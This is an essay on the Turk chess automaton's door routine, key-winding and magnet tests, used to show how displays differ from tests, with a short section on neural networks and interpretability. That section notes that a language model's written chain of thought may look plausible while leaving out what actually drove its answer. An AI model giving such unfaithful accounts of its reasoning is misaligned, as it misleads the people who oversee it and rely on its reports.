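# The chess-playing Turk's open doors and magnet tests, and what showing a machine's workings proves about AI systems

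## What it means to show a machine's workings as proof of honesty

The Turk, or Automaton Chess Player, was a chess-playing machine that drew crowds in Europe and America for more than half a century. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official of the Habsburg court, built it to keep a promise to the Empress Maria Theresa, and first showed it at her palace in Vienna in 1770. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress sat behind a wooden cabinet about three and a half feet long, with a chessboard on top, and moved the pieces with its left hand. A strong chess player hidden in the cabinet followed the game from under the board and worked the figure's arm with a lever. The Turk won most of its games. After Kempelen died in 1804, his son sold the machine to Johann Maelzel, a Bavarian musician and showman, who toured Europe with it and, from 1826, the United States. Maelzel died at sea in 1838, and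 a fire in Philadelphia destroyed the Turk on 5 July 1854. Silas Weir Mitchell, whose father had helped to buy and restore the machine, explained how the hidden player operated it in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* in 1857, and added that a careful examination had found no trace of the Turk ever having run without someone in it.

To convince audiences, Kempelen and Maelzel opened the machine's doors, held a candle inside and let doubters bring magnets. Companies that build AI systems now make similar offers when they publish code, print a model's reasoning, release pictures of its inner parts, or cut a robot open on stage. In each case an exhibitor, the person or company presenting the machine, decides what the audience sees. Whether the offer proves anything depends on what it is supposed to prove, and people tend to confuse several different claims.

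### Three claims, and whose honesty

Suppose a bakery has a glass wall through which customers can see a brick oven and no freezer. "There is no freezer back there" is a composition claim, a claim about what is or is not inside. It can be true even if the loaves on the counter come from a factory by van every morning and the oven has nothing to do with them. "This bread came out of that oven" is a causal claim, a claim that the visible parts produce the result. Even if both claims are true, the sign over the till may promise local flour when the baker knows the flour comes from abroad. That would make the honesty claim false, the claim that what the maker (or the machine, if it produces statements) tells people is sincere and not misleading.

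The Turk's audiences went wrong at the first two steps. The composition claim was only partly correct, because the cabinet held a man as well as machinery. The brass pieces on view also did not produce the moves. Mitchell describes them as very thin, put there to deceive, and "no part of the machinery" that did. George Allen, a Philadelphia professor who had known Maelzel, later corrected Mitchell on several points, mostly about where the player sat while the doors were open, but none of his corrections concerned the dummy brass.

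Honesty is more complicated, because the builder of a machine, its presenter and the source of the machine's own statements can each be honest or not. Kempelen spoke candidly about the Turk, calling it a bagatelle, or trifle, and crediting its effect to a bold idea and a lucky choice of methods for producing the illusion. Poe quoted the remark in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* in 1836, and Mitchell thought Kempelen had represented the machine "very honestly". Yet Kempelen began his shows by inviting people to look through a cabinet he had designed to fool them.

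Maelzel was more guarded. Poe, who watched him perform in Richmond, Virginia, wrote that he told the audience he would disclose the machine's mechanism. This was a half-truth at best, since he did show them some machinery. When asked outright whether the Turk was a pure machine, he would not say. In 1827, two boys in Baltimore looked through a window and saw the player climb out of the cabinet, and a newspaper printed the story. According to *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* (Evans, 1939), Maelzel denied it. His silence, unlike the denial, was not a lie, but combined with the display of an open cupboard full of wheels, it may well have misled more people. An honesty claim therefore has to cover misleading conduct as well as false sentences.

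In Kempelen's day, the Turk also answered questions by pointing to letters on a board. People in Leipzig asked about its age, its marital status and its secret. The hidden player gave those answers and was responsible for any insincerity in them. A language model is a harder case because nobody at the company that makes it composes its replies. Even if the company is entirely open about the model, what the model writes about itself can be wrong.

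People also infer what is in the box from the showman's good character. Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant who saw the Turk in May 1827, wrote in his diary that he could not conceive of a man being inside. That would be "a contemptible trick", and he thought the beautiful workmanship of Maelzel's mechanical trumpeter and rope-dancers ruled out trickery. Evans, who reprints the entry, objects that the Turk was built by Kempelen, so it could not well be compared with Maelzel's own machines. A showman could also exhibit one fake among several genuine machines, and someone who had inspected only the trumpeter would not be able to tell. Gilmor later decided that there was an assistant in the cabinet after all.

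### Display and test

A display shows an audience parts of a machine without checking what those parts do. A test is a procedure whose result would probably be different if a particular explanation of the machine's behaviour were false. The Turk's spectators mostly saw displays but believed they had seen tests.

Spectators saw the Turk's wheels and levers, heard Maelzel wind something up, heard gears grating whenever the arm moved, and concluded that the gears moved the arm. In *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen* (1821), Robert Willis, a young Englishman who later became an engineer, asked what evidence there was that the machinery moved at all, or that it had the slightest influence on the arm. Maelzel opened the cabinet only while everything in it stood still and shut it before play began, and anyone can imitate the sound of clockwork. Willis thought that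 a man who had really built such a mechanism would want people to see at least part of it running, and he contrasted the "eager display" of the parts at rest with the "studied concealment" of the same parts during the game.

This argument about motive is only suggestive, since a real inventor might fear that moving parts would give away more than still ones. Willis had a better argument that didn't require seeing inside the machine. The key of a clockwork machine can turn only until the spring is tight, and the amount of winding needed depends on the work the machine does. Willis reported that the Turk sometimes made sixty-three moves on one winding. At other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, or three, and once after none. Each time the key appeared to make the same number of turns. Because a key attached to a fully wound spring could not make a full set of turns, Willis concluded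 that this one drove, at most, a ratchet that made the right noise.

The free-turning key is a test in the strict sense, because real clockwork would have given a different result, but it counts against only the clockwork explanation. A rival explanation is another account of the behaviour that a display or test would have to exclude. Willis sorted the possibilities for automata in general into three: mechanism working alone, mechanism that a person secretly steers, and a mere show of mechanism with a concealed person doing everything. The last two involve a hidden operator, someone who secretly produces behaviour that the audience credits to the machine, whether from inside it or from a distance. The key does not distinguish between a man in the cabinet and a showman pulling the arm with a wire, since neither needs a spring. To decide between them, Willis relied on the observation that Maelzel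 often stood well away from the chest during the game, so if the arm moved then, he was not pulling it.

The same act can test one claim but serve only as a display for another. Opening the cabinet never checked whether the brass moved the arm. It could have fairly tested whether anyone was inside if every compartment had been in view at once, but the player shifted position while the exhibitor worked through the doors in order.

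### How much an observation is worth

Statisticians have a standard measure for this, the likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of an observation under one explanation by its probability under another:

P(observation | explanation A) / P(observation | explanation B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the probability of seeing what you saw if A is true. The ratio matters because of the way it enters into a change of mind. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should alter belief, can take this form:

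odds of A against B afterwards = odds of A against B beforehand × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change. The observation was equally probable under A and B, so it can't be used to distinguish between them, however vivid or entertaining it was.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a spectator arrives believing, at odds of three to one, that clockwork plays the game and not a hidden man. Maelzel opens the small cupboard, which is full of wheels. A clockwork player would certainly contain wheels, but so would a fake, because its exhibitor needs them for the display. The ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, so the spectator's odds should stay at three to one. Now he watches the key, as Willis did. If clockwork drove the arm, the chance of seeing the same number of turns after sixty-three moves and after none might be 0.02, allowing for a miscount.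 If the winding was for show, it might be 0.9. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.9, or 1/45, so the odds change from three to one for clockwork to fifteen to one against.

A likelihood ratio always compares two explanations. The wheels in the Turk's cupboard are evidence against some explanations, such as that the box was empty, but nobody believed those. An exhibitor's claim to have "ruled out" trickery is therefore incomplete unless the exhibitor specifies which trick.

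It also matters who chose the observation. An exhibitor who knows in advance where people will look can make that spot look right whether or not the claim is true, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Evidence is therefore usually worth more when the exhibitor did not prepare it. Willis, for example, counted the turns of a key, a detail Maelzel seems not to have thought worth faking properly.

What a demonstration proves also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand, and here the Turk's critics were partly lucky. Willis ruled out pure clockwork before he had looked at anything, because he held that mechanism "cannot usurp and exercise the faculties of mind". Poe thought he could prove mathematically that a mind was in charge, since each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no move in chess does. Both were right that a person controlled the Turk, but wrong that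 no machine could play chess. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a device that really did play the ending of king and rook against king. Evans still wrote in 1939 that no machine could possibly play chess, and in 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Spectators who wrongly assume that such a machine is impossible learn nothing from a demonstration, whatever it shows. Willis's observations would still help someone examining a machine that might be genuine, but his philosophy would not.

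### What there is to see in a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which raise the same questions in an odd form because an exhibitor can show everything inside one and the audience may still learn little.

A neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the outcome to units in the next layer. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights. A computer runs the network on a vast number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a language model, the input is text, cut into pieces and turned into numbers, and the output is a probability for every piece that might come next. The program picks one, adds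 it to the text and runs again.

After training the weights normally stay fixed, and they are the same whether someone asks the model about chess or about cancer. What changes from one input to the next is the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it handles that particular input. A single unit is enough to show why the distinction matters. Let it have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and let it compute

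output = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂)

where the weights are 2 and −3, and "max" means that a negative result becomes 0. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the output is 2. If both are 1, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. Somebody who has only read the weights knows that x₁ can push the output up and x₂ can push it down. They cannot tell which of these happened on a given occasion, because that depends on the activations.

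With one unit you could look those up. A large language model has many billions of weights, and nothing in it records what x₁ stands for. It might correspond to a word, half of an idea, or several unrelated things at once. Anyone with all the weights and enough computing power can reproduce the model's answer exactly, step by step, and still be unable to explain it in terms a person would recognise as a reason. The composition claim is then as well supported as it could be, since every part is visible, but the causal claim remains unsettled. Interpretability research tries to settle it by explaining a network's behaviour from its weights and activations.

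Many language models work through a problem in words before they answer. Anyone can read this written reasoning, or chain of thought, which isn't true of the model's weights, but it may not be an accurate record of what went on inside. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer in the same way, a piece at a time. The written steps become input for what follows, so they can shape the answer, and sometimes they clearly do. They can also leave out whatever decided it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the behaviour, but a merely plausible one may look identical, so the written reasoning is only a display until someone checks whether it is faithful.

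One way to check is by intervention, which means changing part of a system while it runs to see whether its behaviour changes. In the small unit above, the output was 0 when both inputs were 1. Changing x₂ to 0 and leaving the rest alone raises the output to 2, so x₂ had been holding the output down. This can be worked out by hand for one unit, but in a large model researchers have to work out which of an enormous number of activations to change and what those activations stood for.

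## The Turk's doors: what spectators saw and where the player sat

Nobody in Maelzel's audience could reach into the Turk while it played and change a part to see what happened. Poe describes a rope stretched in front of the machine, with the nearest spectators about twelve feet away. They learned about the inside only during the few minutes when Maelzel opened the cabinet for them. He decided which doors to open, for how long and in what order, and the order mattered a great deal because the cabinet held a man who could move.

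### How the cabinet hid a man

The cabinet had a small cupboard about a third of the length of the chest, a large cupboard beside it, and one drawer running underneath both. From the front it seemed to have three cupboards above two drawers, because two of the three doors opened on the large cupboard and the drawer had two handles and two keyholes.

Mitchell describes a hiding place behind a drawer that was shallower than it looked. The drawer's back panel ran on wheels and could go in only about a foot and a half. When Maelzel pulled the drawer out, its sides caught the panel and drew it forward, so people thought the drawer was as deep as the chest. Behind the panel, a trough a little over a foot wide ran the length of the cabinet. Iron rails nearly three feet long lay in the trough, and on them stood a low seat with greased runners. The player stayed on this seat throughout the exhibition,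 with his legs stretched out behind the drawer, and could slide from one cupboard to the other.

Two thin doors hid the player's movements. One divided the small cupboard, with the dummy brass in front and room for him behind. The other closed off the large cupboard on that side. Each was half as thick as the partition between the cupboards, so when the two lay together they looked like a plain wall from either side. As the player slid into the large cupboard, he pulled one door after him and pushed the other ahead. He had to bend his knees to get in, and a section of the floor lifted to make room for them.

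This arrangement could hold a full-sized man. Mitchell says William Schlumberger, the Alsatian who played for Maelzel in America, was over six feet tall, although Poe, in a passage that Evans reprints, describes him as about medium size with a stoop.

### Maelzel's routine, door by door

Willis and Poe give the same order for the doors. The table shows the player's position at each step, following George Allen's correction of Mitchell, which Evans also reprints.

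| What Maelzel did | What the audience saw | Where the player was |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked the front door of the small cupboard | Wheels and levers, packed close together | In the large cupboard, behind closed doors |
| Opened the small cupboard's back door and held a candle there | Light glimmering through the machinery | Still in the large cupboard |
| Took the candle away and locked that back door | The same machinery, through the open front door | Starting to slide across |
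| Pulled out the drawer and took out the chessmen and a cushion | A drawer apparently as deep as the chest | Settling in behind the brass in the small cupboard |
| Opened the large cupboard at front and back, again with a candle | Dark cloth, a few pieces of brass and nobody inside | Behind the brass, with his legs behind the drawer |
| Wheeled the chest round, lifted the Turk's robe and opened doors in its back and thigh | More machinery, inside the figure | Behind the brass |
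| Closed everything and spent some time at the back | An exhibitor adjusting the works | Getting ready to play |

The concealment depended on locking the small cupboard's back door. Until then, the candle had been a fair test. Its light came through the machinery from behind, which, as Willis pointed out, showed that no large solid body stood between the flame and the spectator's eye. Once Maelzel had shut the door, the space behind the brass was, in Poe's words, "so dark as to defy scrutiny". Maelzel left the front door open, which looked generous but carried no risk. Willis thought it also persuaded people that nothing could go on inside without their noticing.

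The audience correctly observed that there was no man in the small cupboard when the candle was behind it, and none in the large cupboard when its doors were open. Their mistake was to treat these as a single observation of an empty chest, because a man could have moved from one cupboard to the other in between. Willis estimated that nearly half of the interior was out of sight when most people believed they could see all of it.

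Maelzel showed the parts where he had nothing to hide most freely. People could see the few contents of the large cupboard at a glance, yet he opened its back door and held a candle there too. He then left his keys hanging in that door while he wheeled the chest round. Willis thought this carelessness was deliberate, meant to make people forget how promptly Maelzel had locked the other door.

The open doors misled people who were trying to think carefully. In 1819, while the Turk was on show in London, an anonymous Oxford Graduate wrote in *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player* that the interior was "in a great measure, rendered transparent" by the candle. He considered what he called the most obvious solution, that a person sat in the larger chamber, followed the game through a transparent chessboard and guided the Turk's arm. Apart from the transparent board, this was very nearly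 correct. He rejected it immediately because the exhibitor was willing to open everything for inspection before and after play. He then ruled out a person in the next room, because Kempelen had shown the machine in the imperial palace in Vienna, where nobody could have set up such a connection. That left the exhibitor himself, working the arm with a wire or a piece of catgut not much thicker than a hair. His reasoning was orderly, but it led to a wrong answer because he had ruled out the right one at the start.

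According to Mitchell, once Maelzel had closed the doors, the player swung the brass and the partitions against the outer walls, which turned the two cupboards into one space, and took down the green baize that lined it. He had a light, hidden in the Turk's body until he needed it, and a small chessboard of his own with pegged pieces. The Turk's left arm was part of a pantograph, a jointed frame that copies at one end a movement made at the other. When the player set the point of his end in a hole on his own board, the Turk's hand moved to the same square on the board above, and a slight twist opened its fingers. Magnetic indicators under the tabletop showed him his opponent's moves. Before making a move, he started some wheels to make noise.

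### Whether every door stood open at once

One early and influential description of the Turk contradicts this routine. Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, a friend of Kempelen's in Pressburg (now Bratislava), wrote in *Lettres de M. Charles Gottlieb de Windisch sur le Joueur d'Echecs* (1783) that many people wrongly imagined the inventor shut one door as he opened another. According to Windisch, Kempelen wheeled the machine about with the drawer and all the doors of the chest open at the same time and the Turk's robe turned up. If so, a sliding seat would have been useless, because the player would have had no closed cupboard to slide into.

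When Windisch first saw the machine, he suspected that it held a child of ten or twelve, and other people in the room said so aloud. After Kempelen opened it, Windisch looked into every corner, found no space that could have hidden his hat, and gave up the idea with some embarrassment.

Willis answered Windisch with Kempelen's own drawing. Windisch's book had three engravings, and he assured readers that Kempelen had drawn the originals himself and that nothing could be more faithful. The second shows the chest from behind with the Turk's robe up, and Willis pointed out that both of the chest's back doors are closed. Windisch had referred readers to this engraving in the sentence before his claim about the doors. A drawing shows only one moment, but this one shows the moment Windisch was describing, and it comes from the inventor, who would have gained by drawing the doors open.

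Later support for Windisch is weaker than it appears. The Oxford Graduate also describes the front and back doors standing open while the machine turns, but he probably copied this from Windisch, whom he follows closely elsewhere, even on the transparent interior and the ten or twelve moves per winding. Mitchell wrote that Kempelen opened all the doors at once, but said he was relying on contemporaries' descriptions. He wrote that Maelzel used a different order, opening the two front doors together and closing everything before turning the chest. Allen replied that the front doors were "all flying loosely about" as it turned, and that closing them first would have spoiled the effect. Willis, who had watched the show in London, also described them swinging.

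Windisch's account could be right if, as Mitchell believed, the player in Kempelen's day did not slide but lay behind the drawer until the inspection was over. Somebody lying there could have stayed out of sight with every door open, but he would have had to be tiny. Willis put the space at fourteen inches wide, eight inches high and three feet eleven inches long, and that length must be too great, since most descriptions put the whole chest at only three and a half feet long. Allen thought Mitchell's idea came from a misunderstanding. Joseph von Racknitz, a Dresden nobleman, had published a book on the Turk in 1789 with plates of a model he had built, in which the player lay behind the drawer. Mitchell's father, who read no German, took the plates for pictures of Kempelen's machine.

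If the player was safe behind the drawer, Kempelen had no need to keep the back doors closed. He most likely opened and closed the doors in much the same order as Maelzel. Windisch had seen every door open at one time or another, and probably misremembered them as all open at once.

### What Willis inferred, and how much it was worth

Willis had no access to the inside of the machine, and he based his case on what anyone in the room could have noticed. His complaint that Maelzel showed the machinery only at rest is suggestive at best.

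Willis also noticed that Maelzel always opened the doors in the same order. He argued that if Maelzel only wanted to show motionless machinery, the order wouldn't matter and would have varied by chance. This argument is a little stronger, but people who give the same show twice a day fall into habits, and may keep to a fixed order even when they aren't hiding anyone.

The steps that never varied help distinguish a habit from a necessity. Fifteen years after Willis reported perfect regularity, Poe wrote more cautiously that Maelzel never departed from the routine "in any material particular". Maelzel sometimes began with the drawer, but he never opened the large cupboard before he had closed the small one's back door and pulled the drawer out. Somebody following a habit would have no reason to vary only the steps that didn't matter to a hidden player. Poe rightly thought that these small variations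 strengthened the case for a hidden player, and they are better evidence than perfect regularity would have been.

The locked back doors are even stronger evidence of a hidden player. On Maelzel's chest, these doors hung from hinges along their top edge, so they fell shut by their own weight. He locked them anyway before he turned the chest, but left the front doors free to swing. If the chest had held only clockwork, a back door flying open would have shown spectators the wheels they had just seen by candlelight. With a player inside, the small cupboard's back door would have exposed him, since his head was close behind it. Locking it risked making an alert spectator suspicious, and Maelzel gained little by it unless somebody was inside. He is unlikely to have been protecting delicate works, since a careful owner would hardly have left the other doors swinging.

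Willis's best observation against clockwork was still the free-turning key. Windisch's letters strengthen it in a way that Willis, who had read them, did not use. Windisch wrote that the machine could play only ten or twelve moves without rewinding. Unless Maelzel had fitted a much stronger spring, the sixty-three moves that Willis reported on one winding should have been impossible. (Sixty-three is also the number of moves in a complete knight's tour, in which a knight visits every square of the board once, and the Turk performed such tours as an encore. Willis may have counted his sixty-three moves during one of these. The arm still had to make every one of them.)

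The lock and the order of the doors both count in favour of a person in the small cupboard, while the key does not. However, multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would be a mistake. Suppose the order alone favours a hidden player by four to one, and the lock alone by ten to one. Together they would favour one by forty to one only if they were unrelated apart from their connection with the player. But an exhibitor with fixed habits will tend to keep the same order and lock the same door every night, whether or not he is hiding someone. The combined ratio is therefore likely to be lower than forty to one, perhaps not much above ten to one.

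### Right about the man, wrong about his seat

Many people believed that the cabinet had no room for a man, so Willis designed an interior that could hold one. In his version, the large cupboard had a false back, hinged at the top. When the player raised it, part of a cloth partition also rose, opening a way between the cupboards. He entered through a sliding panel at the end of the chest. While the doors were open, he hid much as Allen later described. He stayed out of the small cupboard while the candle was behind it, then moved into its dark rear half, with his legs behind the drawer.

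In Willis's account, the player moved up into the Turk for the game. His head rose above the table, and he watched the board through the figure's waistcoat "as easily as through a veil". He put his left arm into the Turk's left sleeve and worked the fingers with a string. Willis thought the long pipe that the Turk held before each game made its strained posture look natural, since the elbow had to be drawn back to let in a real arm.

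The player stayed down in the chest and moved the Turk's arm with a pantograph. The theory that he looked out through the Turk's breast fitted together very well but was wrong, and Evans concluded that anyone who accepts Mitchell's explanation must abandon it.

Mitchell's account also has weaknesses. His father dictated it nearly twenty years after restoring the machine. He had reassembled it from five packing cases of jumbled parts, using Willis's drawings and Racknitz's plates, so published guesses may have influenced what he thought he had found. But he hid in one compartment and then the other himself, and a young chess player named Lloyd Smith later gave public exhibitions from inside. The parts were also Maelzel's, unlike any part of Willis's design.

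Poe had already attacked Willis's reasoning. He knew the essay from a Baltimore weekly that didn't name its author, and he agreed with its main conclusion, that somebody was in the box. But he objected to its long description of shifting partitions. Showing that movements might happen in a certain way, he wrote, is "very far from showing that they are actually so effected". He argued that there might be an infinity of other methods, so the chance that this one was correct was as one to infinity.

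Willis's mistake about the seat shows that an explanation can be workable and fit the evidence but still be wrong. His design would have worked, and it accounted for the elbow and the pipe, but Kempelen had built something else. However, a long list of possible methods doesn't make them all equally likely. A quiet, simple method deserves more credence than one that needs a dozen moving walls.

Poe also missed that Willis had refuted the Oxford Graduate, who had argued in effect that a hidden person was impossible. One workable hiding place is enough to do this, even if it is not the real one. Willis claimed to have shown "indisputably" that the effects could be produced without machinery, but claimed only to have made it probable that a person produced them.

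Poe didn't take his own advice either. In his essay for the Southern Literary Messenger, a Richmond magazine, he too raised the player into the Turk's body, and had him reach his right arm across his chest to work machinery under the figure's left shoulder. Both men assumed that a chess player has to see the board. Racknitz had not assumed this in 1789, and according to Evans he came close to explaining how the player really followed the moves, but wrongly hid him behind the drawer. Willis was roughly right about how the player stayed hidden while the doors were open, but wrong about how he followed the game.

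Willis's claim about where the player sat was easy to test. If the player was looking out through the waistcoat, covering it should have stopped him. Mitchell tells a story in which Napoleon wrapped a lady's shawl around the Turk's face, neck and body and still lost. Allen dismissed the shawl story as apocryphal, and neither Willis nor Poe reports trying anything like it.

### Whether the exhibition was a lie

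Kempelen's own statements about the Turk survive mostly at second hand. Poe quotes him calling it a bagatelle, in a remark that closely matches two passages in Windisch. One reports that Kempelen often used the word. The other, on the boldness of the idea and the choice of methods, is in Windisch's own words, and adds that Kempelen presented the machine as "not without merit" mechanically. Kempelen's candour seems genuine, but the evidence for it comes from a friend, and Poe's version is harsher, since it has him call the Turk a "very ordinary piece of mechanism".

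Kempelen's conduct fits the modest view. Engelsberg Ideas' *The true genius of automata* says that the Turk's popularity worried him, and that he took it apart soon after first showing it. Windisch adds that he turned down large offers for it and told would-be visitors that its journeys had damaged it, until Emperor Joseph II wanted it for some guests.

Kempelen was not candid about everything, though. During games he kept a small casket on a side table and occasionally looked into it. Windisch wrote that most people thought it was there only to distract them, but Kempelen firmly assured him that the Turk could not play without it, and said everyone would see this was true when he published the secret. Nothing in the machine that Mitchell describes needs a casket, and Mitchell also thought it was meant to mislead people. Unless it had some use that left no trace, Kempelen told his friend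 Windisch a falsehood, and Windisch printed it. Kempelen admitted that the Turk was an illusion, but people could not tell from that admission which of his statements were part of the illusion.

Many spectators knew the Turk was an illusion. Windisch accepted from the start that it must be one, as its inventor and every reasonable person would agree, and said the difficulty was to find out what the illusion consisted of. In December 1782 Valltravers recommended Kempelen to Benjamin Franklin in a letter printed with Mitchell's article. He took it for granted that someone was directing the Turk, writing that he had seen it play twice "without discovering his intelligent director anywhere in or about him". For people like these, opening the doors was part of the act, much like a conjuror rolling up his sleeves, and did not deceive them about whether there was a trick.

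Others believed that no person controlled the Turk. Windisch saw an old lady cross herself and hide in a window recess, in case an evil spirit was driving the machine. Poe complained in 1836 that men of mechanical genius still pronounced it a pure machine. The name "Automaton Chess Player" encouraged this belief. George Walker, a chess writer, held in *The Chess Automaton* that a device depending entirely on human aid was not an automaton but "a spurious scion of the tree". By his definition, every poster that advertised the Turk under that name was false.

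Maelzel benefited from the uncertainty. The Lost Museum Archive's *Automaton Chess Player, 1770* reports that the American showman P. T. Barnum said he had learned from how Maelzel used the press to start arguments about whether the attraction was genuine. Once the public expected such publicity, even an exposure could be mistaken for advertising. When the Baltimore newspaper printed the boys' story in 1827, the *National Intelligencer* in Washington suggested that Maelzel had planted it to keep up interest in his show. Evans, drawing on Allen, says the public believed Maelzel.

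Later writers have wondered why so few people concluded that a man was hidden in the box. The essayist Adam Gopnik, as 18th Century Common summarises him in *"The Mechanical Turk" and Automata of the 18th Century*, thinks they wanted the beautiful solution, an extraordinary machine, rather than the cynical and ugly one. A BBC essay, *Chess and 18th Century artificial intelligence*, says that common sense should have been enough, because a real chess-playing machine would have had to be the latest in a long sequence. This is a better reason for doubt than Willis's or Poe's, because it requires only that chess machines be unlikely to appear without simpler ones before them, not that they be impossible.

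People who expected a trick also reached the wrong conclusions, so the wish for a beautiful machine can't be the whole explanation. Windisch knew that the Turk was an illusion, but he gave up his theory of a hidden child after he saw the doors open. The Oxford Graduate had heard that Kempelen once hinted that his invention's chief merit was how well it deceived spectators, and took this as a sign that the exhibitor was secretly pulling a thread.

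## The Turk's magnet tests: what they excluded and what they left open

Spectators who saw no man behind the Turk's doors but still expected a trick would naturally suspect the exhibitor next, and magnets were an obvious way for him to work it. According to Mitchell, Kempelen made his boast to Maria Theresa in 1769 while they watched a Frenchman named Pelletier perform magnetic experiments. The Turk debuted some months later, so people at court would have had magnets in mind.

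Kempelen walked about the room while the Turk played, and encouraged people to bring magnets and iron bars up to the cabinet. Sometimes a large magnet stood beside the board during play. Poe reports that Maelzel, too, would let even the most powerful loadstone, a lump of naturally magnetic iron ore, stay on the box for the whole exhibition. The Turk still played as usual.

The magnet tests addressed the theory that the exhibitor steered the figure from outside with a magnet, perhaps one hidden in his clothes. Poe called this untenable, because any other magnet in a spectator's pocket would then upset the whole mechanism. He overstated the point, since the nearest spectators sat about twelve feet from the machine, and a pocket magnet has very little effect at that distance. The loadstone on the box is much better evidence. If an exhibitor standing several feet away could move the Turk's arm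 with a magnet he could carry, something inside the figure had to respond to a very feeble pull, and a strong loadstone a foot or two away should have overwhelmed that pull. The loadstone caused no trouble, so the test ruled out outside magnetic control.

The result did not rule out other ways of steering the figure from outside. The wire or catgut that the Oxford Graduate proposed would still work next to a loadstone. Some people thought that Maelzel controlled the figure mechanically through the feet of the box. Poe replied that Maelzel would roll the machine to any part of the room on request, even during a game. That rules out a fixed linkage through the floor, but not a thread in the exhibitor's hand.

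### The magnets under the board

The Turk did contain magnets, but the exhibitor didn't use them to steer it. They told the hidden player what his opponent had done.

In Mitchell's account, the underside of the chessboard was hollowed out beneath each square, leaving only a thin layer of wood. A small iron disc hung on a balanced lever under each of the sixty-four squares, and the squares were numbered so that the player could read them from below. Only the opponent's chessmen had magnets inside them, since the player already knew where he had put the Turk's.

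At the start of a full game, then, sixteen discs clung to the underside of the board and forty-eight hung free. If the opponent wanted to move a pawn from square 12 to square 28, he first lifted it, and disc 12 dropped and swung for several seconds, which gave the hidden player time to notice it. When the opponent set the pawn down, disc 28 jumped up and stuck. The hidden player made the same move on his own pegged board and considered his reply.

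The discs showed that a magnetised piece had moved from one square to another, but not whether it was a pawn or a queen. The hidden player knew that from his own board, so he had to record every move correctly, because one mistake would leave that board wrong for the rest of the game.

In Maelzel's shows the opponent usually didn't touch the Turk's board. He sat at a separate table near the rope, and Maelzel walked back and forth, copying each side's moves onto the other board. The opponent therefore had little chance to notice anything odd about the Turk's chessmen.

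Joseph von Racknitz, the Dresden nobleman, had published nearly all of this in 1789. Evans explains that he proposed magnets in the chessmen and, instead of iron discs, magnetised needles set into hollows under the squares. His version would probably have been easier to disturb, since a freely turning needle responds to a weak or distant magnet, while a disc hanging by its own weight moves only when the pull is strong enough to lift it. But he had the principle right forty-seven years before Poe dismissed the magnet.

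Poe knew of the book and called its theory silly. He gave its author as "Freyhere", a garbling of *Freiherr*, the German for baron, and mentioned only the idea of a thin boy hidden in a drawer. His description of the boy matches, almost word for word, a letter by the English traveller Thomas Collinson, printed in Hutton's *Mathematical Dictionary*. The letter makes the same mistake with the name. Poe had probably never seen Racknitz's pages on magnets. If so, he rejected a correct account of how the player followed the game because it appeared with an incorrect account of where he hid.

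### Where the loadstone stood

The Turk relied on magnets, so another magnet could interfere with it, but only near the chessboard. The board was eighteen inches square and the chest three and a half feet long, so if the board sat in the middle, about a foot of tabletop was bare at either end. A loadstone placed there in full view would seem to be right against the machinery but would not be very near most of the discs.

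A magnet's field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance once you are well away from it. Suppose the magnet in a pawn sits half an inch from the disc below it and the loadstone is ten inches from the nearest disc. The loadstone is twenty times as far away, so it would have to be about 20³, or 8,000, times as strong as the pawn's magnet to produce the same field there. A much weaker loadstone would leave the disc hanging. The cube rule is only approximate at half an inch, but the general size of the answer is right.

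If someone moved the same loadstone onto the board, it would lift the discs under it and perhaps some of their neighbours. The hidden player would see discs stuck to squares that were empty on his own board, and if the opponent then moved a piece onto or off one of those squares, the disc there would stay still. The hidden player could often have worked out the missing half of the move in a quiet corner, but in the middle of the board he might soon have lost track. He might have got around this with a pair of numbered brass discs, one inside the cabinet and one outside, joined by a rod so that he and the exhibitor could signal numbers to each other. This device could in principle have signalled the number of a square, though the surviving accounts don't describe its use against a magnet.

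The Turk's exhibitors could therefore allow magnets freely as long as they stayed off the board. Poe's phrase "on the box" could mean either the board or a place where a magnet posed no risk to the exhibitors, so a sceptic would have wanted to choose the spot himself.

Mitchell tells a story in which Napoleon, in his second game against the Turk, put a large magnet on the board itself. Maelzel smiled and moved it so that it wouldn't hamper the game, and the Turk won again. If this happened, moving the magnet was suspicious, but less so than it looks to someone who knows the secret, because a large magnet on a chessboard would be in the way of the game regardless.

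Napoleon's magnet test probably didn't happen. George Allen's account of Napoleon's encounter with the Turk contradicts Mitchell's and is more plausible. Mitchell credits an eyewitness whom he doesn't name. He says Frederick the Great left the Turk in a garret at Potsdam, where it stayed for years until Maelzel repaired it when Napoleon arrived in Berlin in 1806. But Evans points out that Kempelen never sold the machine to Frederick and owned it until he died. Other accounts place the encounter at Schönbrunn Palace in 1809 and have Napoleon try illegal moves, with no magnet. Mitchell also knew exactly where a magnet would do harm, and his story puts the magnet there, so it may have come partly from people who knew the Turk's secret.

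### What undisturbed play should have changed

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a spectator could learn from a loadstone that stayed safely at the side. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.2 to pure mechanism, 0.3 to outside magnetic control and 0.5 to a hidden player. If the exhibitor is steering with a magnet, the chance of undisturbed play is low, say 0.05, but not zero, because the loadstone might be weaker than it looks. If the Turk is pure mechanism or has a player inside, the chance is 0.95.

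He updates each starting probability by multiplying it by the chance of what he saw under that hypothesis, then dividing the result by the sum of the products, which is 0.68.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of undisturbed play | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mechanism | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Outside magnetic control | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Hidden player | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.70 |

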